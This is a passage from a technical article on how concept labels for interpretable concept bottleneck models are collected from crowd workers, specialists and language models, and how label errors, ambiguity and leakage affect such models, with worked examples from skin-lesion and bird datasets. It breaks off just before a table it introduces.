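# Collecting concept labels for interpretable models: crowd workers, experts and language models

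## What concept labels are and how a model uses them

A concept label records a judgement about whether, or how strongly, a named property (the concept) is present in one input. For example, the labels for a thousand photographs of skin might record whether each one shows a blue-whitish veil. Researchers collect concept labels to build interpretable models, whose steps from input to answer a person can follow. The labels tie the intermediate steps to words that people already use.

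A small classifier for magnified photographs of skin lesions might estimate three concepts and then decide whether the lesion looks suspicious for melanoma, a skin cancer. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020) defines all three, drawing on dermatologists' standardised terminology. An atypical pigment network is a grid of pigmented lines whose colour, thickness and spacing vary. A blue-whitish veil is a structureless blue blotch under a whitish haze. Irregular streaks are brown-black extensions that sit unevenly along the lesion's edge.

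Dermatologists already add up these signs by hand. *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* (Kato, Horimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes the seven-point checklist, which gives 2 points for an atypical network, 2 for a blue-whitish veil and 1 for irregular streaks. A lesion with a total of 3 or more is suspicious. The checklist has four other criteria, which the small classifier leaves out.

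### The concept bottleneck model

A model built this way is called a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a name that comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). Its concept extractor, g, turns an input x into a list of predicted concepts, and its final layer, f, turns those predictions into an answer, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). The bottleneck is the restriction that the final layer receives only the predicted concepts.

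The extractor is usually a large neural network that nobody can read directly. The final layer is usually linear, according to *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on CBMs (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026). A linear layer multiplies each concept's value by a weight and adds up the results, which a reader can check by hand.

Suppose that the extractor gives one lesion 0.9 for atypical network, 0.1 for veil and 0.2 for streaks. With the checklist's points as weights, the total is 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2, which is below 3, so the lesion passes as unsuspicious. The network contributed 1.8 of the 2.2. (A real CBM would learn its weights from data.)

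### Two losses and three ways to train

Training requires images that carry both concept labels and the correct answer. A loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse, and training adjusts the model to shrink it. CBMs have two. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, write them as follows, with k for the number of concepts and p for the probability that the model gives to the recorded value:

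- concept loss: L_C = the average over images of −(1/k) Σ log p(c_j | x)
- answer loss: L_Y = the average over images of −log p(y | x)

For the lesion above, suppose the labels mark the network and veil as present and the streaks as absent. The three loss terms are then −log 0.9 = 0.11, −log 0.1 = 2.30 and −log 0.8 = 0.22, with a mean of 0.88. Most of the loss comes from the veil, so training pushes the extractor to score the veil higher on images like this one. If the annotator had missed the veil and labeled it absent, the veil's term would be only 0.11, and training would reinforce the extractor's mistake.

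Koh and colleagues compared three ways to combine the losses. In independent training, the extractor learns from images and concept labels, while the final layer learns separately from the concept labels. When the model is used, the final layer receives the extractor's noisy predictions instead of the clean labels it learned from. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) gives this mismatch as a reason for the weaker performance of independent training. Sequential training avoids the mismatch by training the extractor first and then training the final layer on its predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise L_Y + λL_C, where λ sets the weight of the concept loss. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concept labels.

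In one test, the models used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to grade severity from 0 to 3 on knee x-rays. The dataset had 36,369 data points. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.44 for the independent model, 0.42 for the sequential and joint models and 0.44 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy here. It did reduce accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species with crowd-sourced labels, where the joint model misidentified 20% and the independent and sequential models about 24%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

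### Correcting a concept, and probing for one

A dermatologist who looks at the lesion above and sees a veil can replace the 0.1 with 1. The total then rises from 2.2 to 4.0, and the model's answer changes to "suspicious" without any retraining. Correcting a predicted concept so that the model recomputes its answer is called an intervention.

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing the model's predictions with the values that radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, as one would expect, since its final layer had been trained on true values. A joint model with λ at only 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true concepts. Its number for "bone spur" no longer matched what a radiologist means by the term, so the correct value made the final layer's prediction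 less accurate. No radiologist used the models in these simulations, and Koh and colleagues say that showing a benefit to a working radiologist would take more careful human studies.

Concept labels can also be used without a CBM, to train probes. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from the internal activations of a trained network. Lucieri and colleagues took an existing lesion classifier and used labelled images to find, for each concept, the boundary in the network's activations between images with the concept and images without it. The direction perpendicular to that boundary is the concept activation vector. They then calculated, for every image of a given diagnosis, whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for the diagnosis. The share of images whose score would rise indicates how far the network relies on the concept.

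Probes need labels as much as CBMs do, and they may recover concepts less accurately. On the knee x-rays, the best probes of an ordinary network predicted the concepts with an error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the CBMs. Probes also do not let users correct a concept, because users can find a concept in a network without knowing how to change that concept alone.

### Which concepts, and who judges

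Anyone collecting concept labels has to decide which concepts to include and who judges each input. Knab and colleagues call these concept semantics and concept grounding, and criticize earlier work for conflating them. In the skin example, dermatologists chose the concepts when they agreed on the checklist, but someone still has to check every photograph against it.

One party can choose the concepts and another can judge whether each is present. *CBVLM* (2025) uses concepts that dermatologists chose, but a vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images and text together, does the judging. For example, the VLM reads a description of a blue-whitish veil and answers whether the image shows one. A project could also take its list of concepts from a language model and pay people to judge the images. Some methods find recurring patterns in the data first and name them afterwards.

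The labels themselves come from three sources:

- Crowd workers are people who do small paid tasks online, usually without training in the subject. They can tell whether a bird has a hooked bill. Few could recognise an atypical pigment network.
- Specialists bring that training, at a much higher wage. For *Dermoscopy of early melanomas*, 106 dermatologists from 14 European countries marked 11 features as present or absent, each working through 30 cases.
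- Language models and VLMs produce machine labels. Debole and colleagues describe two methods for images: calculate how closely an image matches a written description of the concept, which gives a graded score, or ask the VLM outright, which gives a yes or no.

### What can be wrong with a label

The simplest fault in a label is error, such as a label of "absent" when the veil is present. Finding errors requires a more trustworthy judgement than the label itself, and studies usually use one set of human labels, called the reference labels, for this.

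Ambiguity is harder to spot, because an ambiguous label can be correct. Lucieri and colleagues used two public collections of lesion images. One, derm7pt, separates 96 images with regular streaks, a sign of a benign lesion, from 237 with irregular streaks, a sign of melanoma. The other, PH², has 30 images labelled only "streaks", so even an accurate label may not show which kind the annotator saw. A value of zero can also be ambiguous. Knab and colleagues point out that in many CBMs it can mean weak evidence, definite absence or "unknown".

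Incompleteness is a fault of the whole concept set. A set is complete for a task if, once its concepts are known, the image holds no further information about the answer. A lesion with an atypical vascular pattern (2 points) and regression structures (1 point) scores 3 on the full checklist but 0 in the three-concept classifier, however carefully people label the three concepts. This matters in practice because some melanomas have little or no pigment, and Kato and colleagues note that atypical vessels are often the only clue to them. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real datasets seldom have a complete set, since nobody can name every useful concept beforehand. The reader may also need concepts that the task does not. Concept alignment is a separate matter, and concerns whether the model's "veil" matches what a particular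 reader means by the word.

Disagreement is the fault that researchers measure most often. Suppose that dermatologists A and B each judge 100 lesions for an atypical network (the numbers are invented):

| | B: present | B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: present | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: absent | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 lesions. Some of that agreement would arise by luck. If each said "present" at random 30% of the time, they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of lesions. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually fill:

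κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters most for rare concepts. Suppose A and B both see a veil in 2 lesions, only A sees one in 10 others, only B sees one in another 10, and neither sees one in the remaining 78. They again agree on 80% of the lesions, but chance alone would now give 79% agreement, so kappa falls to 0.05.

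Kappa values near the middle of the scale are common among specialists. In *Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas*, seven dermatologists judged the images, and one of them, with over 20 years of experience, served as the benchmark for the other six. On atypical pigment network, four of the six had a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 with the benchmark, which is conventionally called moderate agreement, and the other two scored lower. Even a high kappa would not have shown that the labels were correct, because annotators who share a misconception can also agree closely.

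### Leakage

A model's prediction for a concept can also carry information that the concept does not contain, which is called leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a CBM to tell odd digits from even ones using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were absent from every image, so a final layer that relied on the true labels could only guess, with 50% accuracy. The final layer reached 69% when its input was the extractor's predicted probabilities.

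The extractor was trained first, without reference to the odd-or-even task. Its probabilities still leaked information about the task, because they reflect how far an image lies from the concept's boundary. Some digits look slightly more like a 4 than others, and those small differences helped separate odd from even. In the skin classifier, veil scores of 0.10 and 0.14 both mean "no veil", but the difference might reflect the lesion's size or redness. The final layer can use that difference, and a reader of the explanation would attribute the effect to the veil.

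Missing concepts make leakage worse. In artificial data where the answer depended on three concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues gave a jointly trained CBM only two of them. It scored 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a network that received the true values of the same two concepts scored 0.875. The CBM scored higher because its values for the two concepts also carried information about the third. High task accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a concept list is complete.

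Espinosa Zarlenga argues, against the usual view, that leakage should not always be removed. When the concept list is incomplete, a model that cannot leak loses accuracy, and some leakage is benign as long as the model still answers well when a person corrects its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that users cannot fully reconstruct the reasoning of a model that leaks, but attributes this to the missing concepts, which would leave the explanation partial even without leakage.

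### What labels cost

The cost of human labels is a product of five numbers:

cost = inputs × concepts × annotators per item × time per judgement × wage

If 3 annotators each judge 20 concepts in 10,000 images, at 5 seconds per judgement, they make 600,000 judgements in about 833 hours of work. The labels would cost $12,500 at $15 an hour, or $125,000 at a specialist's rate of $150 an hour. This estimate excludes writing definitions, training annotators and settling disputes.

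Using one specialist instead of three cuts the larger bill to about $41,700, but with only one judgement per item, nobody can calculate kappa or outvote a mistake. Adding a concept later also raises the cost, because the annotators have to go through all 10,000 images again. With three annotators, each new concept adds about 42 hours of work and costs $625, or $6,250 if they are specialists.

Concept labels may offset some of their expense by reducing the amount of training data a model needs. On the knee x-rays, a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data performed about as well as the ordinary network did with all of it. Koh and colleagues suggest that this suits medicine, where getting a new case can require an invasive procedure, but a doctor who has to look at the image anyway can add a few labels with little extra work.

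## Crowd-sourced labels: bird attributes and the cost of errors

The most widely used crowd-sourced concept labels describe the birds in CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) looked at 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020 and found CUB in 72 of them.

Wah, Branson and colleagues built CUB, described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, as a hard test of telling similar species apart, not for interpretable models. They note that even expert birdwatchers can barely distinguish some pairs.

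### Collecting the labels

Wah and colleagues took the photographs from Flickr and had several workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, check each one. The attributes came from a website that helps people identify birds. There are 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, and most describe the colour, pattern or shape of one part of the bird. The belly colour group, for example, has 15 choices.

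Grouping the attributes saves labour. The workers' screen asked 28 questions about a photograph, one per group, and the answers filled in all 312 labels. For the whole collection, that makes about 330,000 questions instead of 3.7 million. At 5 seconds per question and $15 an hour, one worker per photograph would cost about $6,900 instead of $76,600. (These rates are only illustrative, and choosing among 15 colours takes longer than answering yes or no.)

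According to the notes distributed with *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, the record for each label holds the worker's answer, the worker's own rating of how certain they were, and the seconds spent. Sometimes a worker cannot answer because the bird is swimming or a branch covers the part in question. Skirzyński and colleagues count CUB's "not visible" answers as missing labels.

Wah and colleagues warned that attributes are more open to error and personal judgement than species names. They located body parts such as the beak by taking the median of five workers' clicks on each photograph. They described no similar step for the attributes, but hoped that other researchers would find good ways to combine several workers' answers.

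### One vote per species

Koh and colleagues considered the raw attribute labels too noisy to use directly, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the photographs of a species had a label, every photograph of that species was given it. They also dropped the rarer attributes, which left the 112 concepts that later papers usually start from.

Suppose a species has 60 photographs, as most in CUB do, and workers marked "black wing" in 40 of them. The vote sets all 60 to "yes". In some of the other 20, the worker may have overlooked a black wing, and the vote corrects those labels. In others a branch hides the wing, and the photograph is now labelled "yes" for a wing that nobody can see. If workers had marked only 28, the vote would have set all 60 to "no", including the 28 in which someone saw a black wing.

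Voting removes scattered mistakes very well. If every bird of the species has black wings and each label has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least half of the 60 labels are wrong is about 1 in 1,000. But voting cannot remove a mistake that workers share. If most people call a certain dark brown "black", voting will probably give every bird of a species with wings of that color the wrong label.

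The vote also makes "black wing" a fact about the species instead of the photograph, so all photographs of a species share the same 112 labels. Training then rewards the extractor for predicting "black wing" even when the wing is hidden. The extractor can only do that by using other clues to the species, so its concept predictions partly depend on the species identification they are supposed to explain.

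Two experiments give a rough idea of how much the vote matters. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a CBM on the raw labels for the first 25 species, keeping all 312 attributes. It identified 39.6% of the birds, or 70.6% when the recorded values replaced all its predicted concepts. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) followed Koh and colleagues' set-up with all 200 species and reported 74.3% and 99.8%. The result on raw labels comes from a single training run with about 1,400 photographs, but 25 species should be easier to tell apart than 200. Much of the near-perfect score after correction probably comes from the vote, which gives almost every species its own code.

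Some later work attributes these labels to experts. Park and colleagues, for instance, call them "expert annotations" in a separate test of labels from ChatGPT. That description fits the list of attributes better than the labels, because the list comes from a birdwatching tool but Mechanical Turk workers judged the photographs. A model that scores well against CUB's labels therefore agrees with a vote of crowd workers, who might have answered differently from an ornithologist.

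### Asking annotators how sure they are

A yes-or-no label doesn't record how sure the annotator was. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023) relabelled part of CUB's test set with graded judgements to make a dataset called CUB-S. They recruited annotators through Prolific, another platform for paid online work. Each annotator went through all 28 groups for a photograph, ticked the attributes that might apply and gave each one a value up to 100. An annotator unsure between two wing colours could give 70 to black and 30 to brown. Unticked attributes counted as 0.

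Most photographs in CUB-S have only one annotator, so the dataset shows more about individual annotators' uncertainty than about agreement between them. Many annotators assigned more than 100 points within a group. That is reasonable for some groups, because a wing can be both black and white, but Collins and colleagues think annotators probably also overestimated their confidence. A 70 from one person may therefore mean the same as a 50 from another. Collins and colleagues also found signs that the usual filtering of CUB's attributes discards some that annotators consider relevant.

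Uncertainty matters most when a person corrects the model. A dermatologist who is unsure about the skin classifier's veil score might correct it to 0.6 instead of 1. The total would then be 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.2, and the lesion would still count as suspicious. With 0.4, the total would be 2.8, and the lesion would no longer count as suspicious.

Collins and colleagues varied the uncertainty in the training labels and in the corrections. In one test, they corrected 8 of 13 concepts, chosen at random. Uncertainty in the corrections had a large effect on accuracy, but uncertainty in the training labels had little. Training on graded labels therefore did not prepare the model for users who were unsure of their corrections. Most simulated interventions supply correct values with full confidence, so they probably overstate the benefit of real corrections.

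### What random errors do to a model

Park and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels by adding errors to two datasets, CUB and AwA2. AwA2 has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes. Before training, they flipped each yes-or-no concept label independently, with a fixed probability between 0 and 40%. They used independent training and averaged the results over three runs.

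| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB: species correct | 74.3% | 57.7% | 50.3% | 23.3% | 4.0% |
| CUB: concepts correct | 96.5% | 93.8% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 85.4% |
| CUB: species correct after correcting every concept | 99.8% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 89.4% | 53.1% |
| AwA2: animal correct | 86.5% | 85.5% | 82.3% | 77.1% | 41.9% |
| AwA2: concepts correct | 78.5% | 78.4% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 75.3% |

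On CUB, flipping 10% of the labels lowered task accuracy by 16.6 points, and flipping 40% left the model almost useless. Concept accuracy fell by only 11.1 points over the same range, to 85%, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed how much task accuracy had fallen.

AwA2 held up much better than CUB until the highest level of noise. One likely reason is that AwA2 has about 750 photographs per animal, while CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, so random errors are more likely to average out in AwA2.

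Park and colleagues also replaced some species labels with wrong ones. Wrong species labels alone did little harm, while wrong concept labels alone did almost as much harm as both kinds of error together. They attribute this to the final layer, a single linear layer with too little capacity to memorise wrong species labels.

The absolute accuracies may be somewhat inflated, because Park and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection that shares photographs with CUB, according to the dataset's page at Caltech. That overlap would not explain the fall from 74.3% to 4.0%.

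### Why a small loss per concept ruins the answer

Part of the explanation is that a CBM needs many concepts at once. With 112 concepts, an accuracy of 96.5% means about 4 wrong concepts per photograph, and 85.4% means about 16. Two species of sparrow may differ in only a few concepts, so 16 errors can easily lead the model to mistake one for the other.

Label errors also reduce accuracy much more for some concepts than for others, which the average does not show. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy drops by more than the mean drop, and about 23% of the concepts (roughly 26 of the 112) qualify. Some concepts will always lose more than the average, but the size of the gap is surprising. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the others, so the susceptible concepts accounted for nearly all of the loss.

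Rarity may explain much of this. Take a concept that is present in 10% of photographs. After 40% of its labels are flipped, the share marked "present" is

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.06 + 0.36 = 42%.

Only 6 of every 42 "present" labels, or one in seven, are now true. For a concept present in half of the photographs, 60% would still be true. Park and colleagues likewise suggest that flips obscure rare but informative concepts. An extractor that can no longer recognise a rare concept does best by always predicting "absent", which is wrong for every bird that has it. That could be why accuracy on the susceptible concepts fell below the 50% expected from random guessing.

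Park and colleagues also suspect that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous. This experiment cannot confirm that, because it flipped labels at random, regardless of a concept's meaning. But similar concepts were susceptible in runs with different random flips, so the pattern is not due to which particular labels were flipped.

The susceptible concepts are also the ones that the species prediction depends on. For each species, Park and colleagues listed the five concepts with the largest weights in a model trained on clean labels. For 189 of the 200 species, all five were susceptible. A concept that is rare among birds is good evidence for the few species that have it, so the final layer gives it a large weight.

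Flipped labels also damage the final layer, because in this set-up it learns from them too. Correcting every concept bypasses the extractor, so any remaining mistakes come from the final layer. With 20% of labels flipped, the model reached 95.7% accuracy after full correction, so the final layer was nearly intact and the extractor caused most of the loss. With 40% flipped, even full correction reached only 53.1%, well below the 74.3% that a model trained on clean labels achieves without any correction.

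For Le Conte's sparrow, the clean model relied on features such as a grey back. With 20% of labels flipped, the order of the most important concepts hardly changed. With 40% flipped, "grey back" had almost no weight, and concepts irrelevant to the bird had gained influence and would appear in the explanation.

Noise in the training labels also makes a model's accuracy more sensitive to mistakes by the person who corrects it. When Park and colleagues deliberately entered a few wrong values, models trained on noisy labels lost much more accuracy than models trained on clean labels, which lost little.

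Joint training gives a very different picture:

| CUB, 40% of labels flipped | Species correct | Concepts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 4.0% | 85.4% |
| Sequential training | 6.1% | 85.4% |
| Joint training | 50.1% | 57.3% |

The joint model still got half of its answers right when its concept predictions were close to chance, so it must have leaked information about the species through its concept values. On AwA2, at the same noise level, it identified 81.7% of animals with only 57.4% of concepts correct. A project that checked only the final answers would conclude that poor labels had done little harm, even though the explanations had become useless.

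### What two remedies recover

Park and colleagues tested one remedy during training and another when the model is in use. The training remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Ordinary training measures how the loss changes around the current weights and moves them downhill. SAM first shifts the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, measures the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original weights. In symbols, it looks for weights w that minimise

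max L(w + ε), over all shifts ε no longer than ρ,

where ρ is the chosen distance. The result is a set of weights at which small changes barely affect the loss. Park and colleagues show, for a simplified two-layer model, that this acts like a penalty on large weights and activations, which makes it harder for the model to fit individual wrong labels.

SAM raised task accuracy on CUB modestly, from 50.3% to 54.2% with 20% of labels flipped and from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% flipped. The gain was larger with no labels flipped, at 4.7 points, so on CUB SAM looks more like a generally better way to train than a way to counter bad labels. AwA2 gives stronger evidence that SAM helps with bad labels, since accuracy rose by 1.3 points on clean labels and 4.7 points with 40% flipped.

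The other remedy is to choose carefully which concepts a person corrects. Correcting the single most susceptible concept raised accuracy by around 10 points when 20% or 30% of labels had been flipped. However, finding the susceptible concepts requires a model trained on clean labels, and anyone who had clean labels would simply use them. Park and colleagues therefore rank concepts by the model's own uncertainty, measured as entropy:

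H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. Entropy is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.69, and falls to 0.33 at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9. The person corrects the concepts with the highest entropy first.

Correcting the most uncertain concepts worked far better than correcting concepts at random. With 20% of labels flipped, five random corrections per photograph raised accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%, while five targeted corrections raised it to 71.2%. Ten targeted corrections raised it to 82.0%, or 85.1% when combined with SAM. With 40% of labels flipped, ten targeted corrections and SAM together reached only 12.4%.

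Park and colleagues offer a proof that the most uncertain concepts are also the most susceptible. The proof assumes that all concepts have roughly equal weight in the final layer, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that susceptible concepts tend to have the largest weights. They acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold, and rely on the correlation they observed between uncertainty and susceptibility, which appears only among the susceptible concepts.

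For a model in regular use, repairing the training labels would soon take less work than correcting the model on each photograph. Because CUB's labels apply to whole species, a clean set needs only 22,400 judgements (200 species × 112 attributes). At ten corrections per photograph, users would make that many judgements after 2,240 photographs. Repairing the labels might not take less work in a project that labels every image separately.

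### Are real mistakes like random flips?

Real annotators do not make mistakes the way Park and colleagues simulated them. The full list of attributes includes 15 belly colours. If a bird has one belly colour and 40% of the labels flip, it would have 0.6 + 14 × 0.4 = 6.2 belly colours on average. No worker would tick six colours for one belly. Even at 10%, the average would be 2.3.

The experiment also flipped labels after the species vote. If the vote had come after the flips, it would have removed most of them. If 40% of the labels for a black-winged species were wrong at random, a vote among 60 photographs would give the wrong result about 7% of the time. The experiment is therefore a better guide to projects that label each image separately, as in medicine, than to CUB as people normally use it. Two patients with the same diagnosis can have different signs, so a vote across patients would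 erase real differences.

Real mistakes tend to cluster. Workers confuse neighbouring colours, struggle with the same blurred photographs and share misconceptions, and some disagreements about colour reflect differences of meaning rather than errors. Park and colleagues tried two error patterns somewhat closer to this clustering. One corrupted labels within a group such as wing colour, and the other corrupted neighbouring concepts in the list together. Both reduced accuracy about as much as independent flips did, though concept accuracy was slightly lower at the 40% level.

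Another test corrupted a photograph's concept labels only if its species label was also wrong. Among the susceptible concepts, uncertainty still correlated with susceptibility. None of these patterns came from observing annotators, so they cannot show how much harm a typical crowd's errors would do.

### Benchmarks with known labels

Experiments on CUB cannot settle the question because nobody knows the true value of every label. Skirzyński and colleagues judge that the dataset has noisy, missing and subjective labels, so a model's failure there could have several causes. They therefore built artificial datasets in which they know every true label and can change one property at a time.

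One dataset contains pictures of two invented types of robot, Glorps and Drents. A robot's type depends on features such as the shape of its head and whether its feet are flat or pointy. Feet come in ten shapes, but only six appear in the training data. Skirzyński and colleagues compared two lists of concepts, both with correct labels. One includes the distinction between flat and pointy feet, while the other has a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes, as annotators might write if they had seen only the training robots.

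| Concept list | CBM before corrections | CBM after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|
| Flat or pointy feet | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Six separate foot shapes | 77.6% | 85.7% |

With the six separate shapes, the CBM scored below the ordinary network's 88%, even after full correction. A robot with an unfamiliar foot gets "no" for all six shapes, so the final layer has no information about whether the foot is flat or pointy. The fully corrected model was right on 77% of those robots and 92% of the rest. Since every label was correct, the concept list alone caused the loss. With this list, three more elaborate kinds of CBM, which let extra information bypass the listed concepts, also did not beat the ordinary network.

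Replacing the labels with scores from CLIP, a VLM that rates how well a text fits an image, gave a worse result. The model trained on CLIP's scores for the list with six foot shapes reached 71.9% accuracy, but supplying the true concept values lowered this to 53.6%. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" the model with its own predictions, rounded to yes or no. This changed none of the yes-or-no answers, yet accuracy on the affected robots fell by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 points for the true values. The model had relied on leakage in the graded scores, which any correction removed.

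The robot example also shows that an average error rate can be misleading. Skirzyński and colleagues let two simulated helpers correct the model, both right about 80% of the time. One was 80% accurate on every concept. The other was a language model that was shown the robots. Its mistakes clustered on whether a robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, where it did no better than chance. The evenly accurate helper achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would bring, and the language model only 11%. When the two swapped only their answers about knees, their results also swapped.

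These errors were in corrections, and errors in training labels may behave differently. Even so, the result is a reason to report label quality for each concept separately, because labels that are 95% accurate overall could still be useless for the one concept that determines the answer.

Errors can also cluster in particular inputs, so that fewer inputs are affected for a given number of errors. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with pictures of completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid if each of its 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 blocks contains every digit once. This gives 27 concepts, and a single wrong one can make a valid board count as invalid. If each concept were wrong independently with probability e, the share of boards with at least one wrong concept would be 1 − (1 − e)^27.

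| Image quality | Concepts correct | Boards with an error, if errors were independent | Boards with an error, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 97.5% | 50% | 25% |
| Blurred | 92.3% | 89% | 59% |

The 5-point drop in concept accuracy more than doubled the share of boards with an error, through the same compounding that ruined the bird models. But the measured shares are well below what independent errors would produce. One misread digit can make a row, a column and a block wrong together, so the errors are concentrated on fewer boards. If crowd workers' mistakes are also concentrated on a few difficult photographs, assuming independent flips would overstate how many photographs have a wrong label at a given error rate.

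## Expert labels: medical images and records

Crowd work fails when the annotators do not know what a concept's name means. Koh and colleagues describe a mild case in the bird photographs, where some workers marked a belly as red and others marked the same species as rufous, a reddish brown. Workers who do not know the word "rufous" will probably choose red, which is nearly right, but they would have no familiar substitute for a medical term like "telangiectasia" (small widened blood vessels visible on the skin).

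Familiar words can be worse than unfamiliar ones, because a worker may not notice that they have a technical meaning. To a dermatologist, a patch is a flat area more than 1 cm across, a plaque is a raised area more than 1 cm across but less than 1 cm high, and a nodule is at least 1 cm high. Untrained workers would all apply the everyday meanings, so a vote among them would not correct the mistake.

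### SkinCon

*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,886 photographs of skin disease that dermatologists labeled with 48 concepts. Of these photographs, 3,230 come from Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection drawn from two online atlases, and 656 come from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), where a biopsy had confirmed every diagnosis. SkinCon's concepts apply to skin disease in general, whereas earlier collections such as derm7pt covered only the signs of melanoma.

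Two dermatologists, with 5 and 6 years of experience, wrote the list of concepts before looking at the photographs. They chose common terms for a lesion's shape, size, colour and texture, consulting a standard textbook, and both had to approve every term. One dermatologist then marked which concepts were present in each photograph. Daneshjou and colleagues supplied no detailed definitions because dermatologists learn these terms in training. The dermatologist also rejected 460 of the 3,690 photographs from Fitzpatrick 17k as unusable.

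More than half of the 48 concepts were too rare to use. Daneshjou and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy levelled off at about 50 example images per concept, and only 22 concepts had that many in Fitzpatrick 17k. Redness (erythema) appeared in 2,139 of the 3,230 photographs, but "burrow", "blue" and "abscess" appeared in only 5 each. At that rate, finding 50 burrows would take about 32,300 photographs. If a dermatologist spent a minute on each, at the $150 an hour assumed earlier, the search would cost about $81,000, compared with $8,000 for the original 3,230. Choosing photographs of diseases that typically show the sign would be much cheaper, but the sign would then be far more common in the dataset than in a clinic.

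Daneshjou and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. In the first, another dermatologist saw 323 of the photographs with their labels and accepted 1,056 of the 1,082 ticks (97.6%). This check could reveal a wrong tick but not a missing one, and seeing the first dermatologist's labels may have influenced the second dermatologist.

In the other check, two more dermatologists labelled 956 photographs from scratch and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time, or 92% on Fitzpatrick 17k. These percentages are not corrected for chance, and the correction could matter a great deal here because the original dermatologist ticked only about 3.3 of the 48 concepts per photograph. If the percentages count concepts that both left unticked as agreement, someone who ticked nothing would have scored 93%.

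On the same assumption, 92% agreement means that two dermatologists disagree on almost 4 concepts per photograph. If each ticks 3.3 concepts, they have only about 1.4 in common, and kappa is about 0.4.

Some of the disagreement comes from the photographs. The definitions of patch, plaque and nodule depend on the lesion's size in centimetres, and Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge that judging size from an image is subjective. Training the labellers more would not solve this, because a photograph without a scale does not show how large the lesion is.

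The labels were still good enough to build a working model. Daneshjou and colleagues started from DeepDerm, an existing network that classifies lesions as benign or malignant, and trained a probe for each of the 22 common concepts. Each probe needed only 50 photographs with the concept and 50 without. The team then trained a linear layer to make the diagnosis from the 22 probe scores alone. The result is a post-hoc CBM, a bottleneck added to an already trained network.

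The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a model scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. On DDI, the AUC rose from 0.595 for the original network to 0.639 for the CBM. Both scores are low, and on the darkest skin tones the CBM reached only 0.542. Some of the gain may come from fitting a new final layer on new images rather than from the concepts.

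The final layer's weights mostly made clinical sense. For example, ulcers and telangiectasia counted towards cancer. But scars counted strongly towards "benign", although skin cancer can return beside the scar of an earlier operation. Daneshjou and colleagues think the images probably included few such cases. A model can therefore learn a misleading rule even if a dermatologist labels every scar correctly.

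### How often specialists agree

Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, measured agreement for each feature separately using Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two annotators. Five dermatologists judged the same 200 lesions, about half of which were melanomas. Two of the dermatologists had less than 5 years' experience with magnified skin images.

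A kappa can be turned into a rough error rate. Suppose that a sign is present in half of the lesions and that each specialist independently misjudges a lesion with probability e. Two specialists agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the observed agreement is (1 − e)² + e². Chance agreement is one half, and the formula for kappa reduces to

κ = (1 − 2e)².

The last two columns below apply this to the measured kappas. The final column assumes that three such specialists vote.

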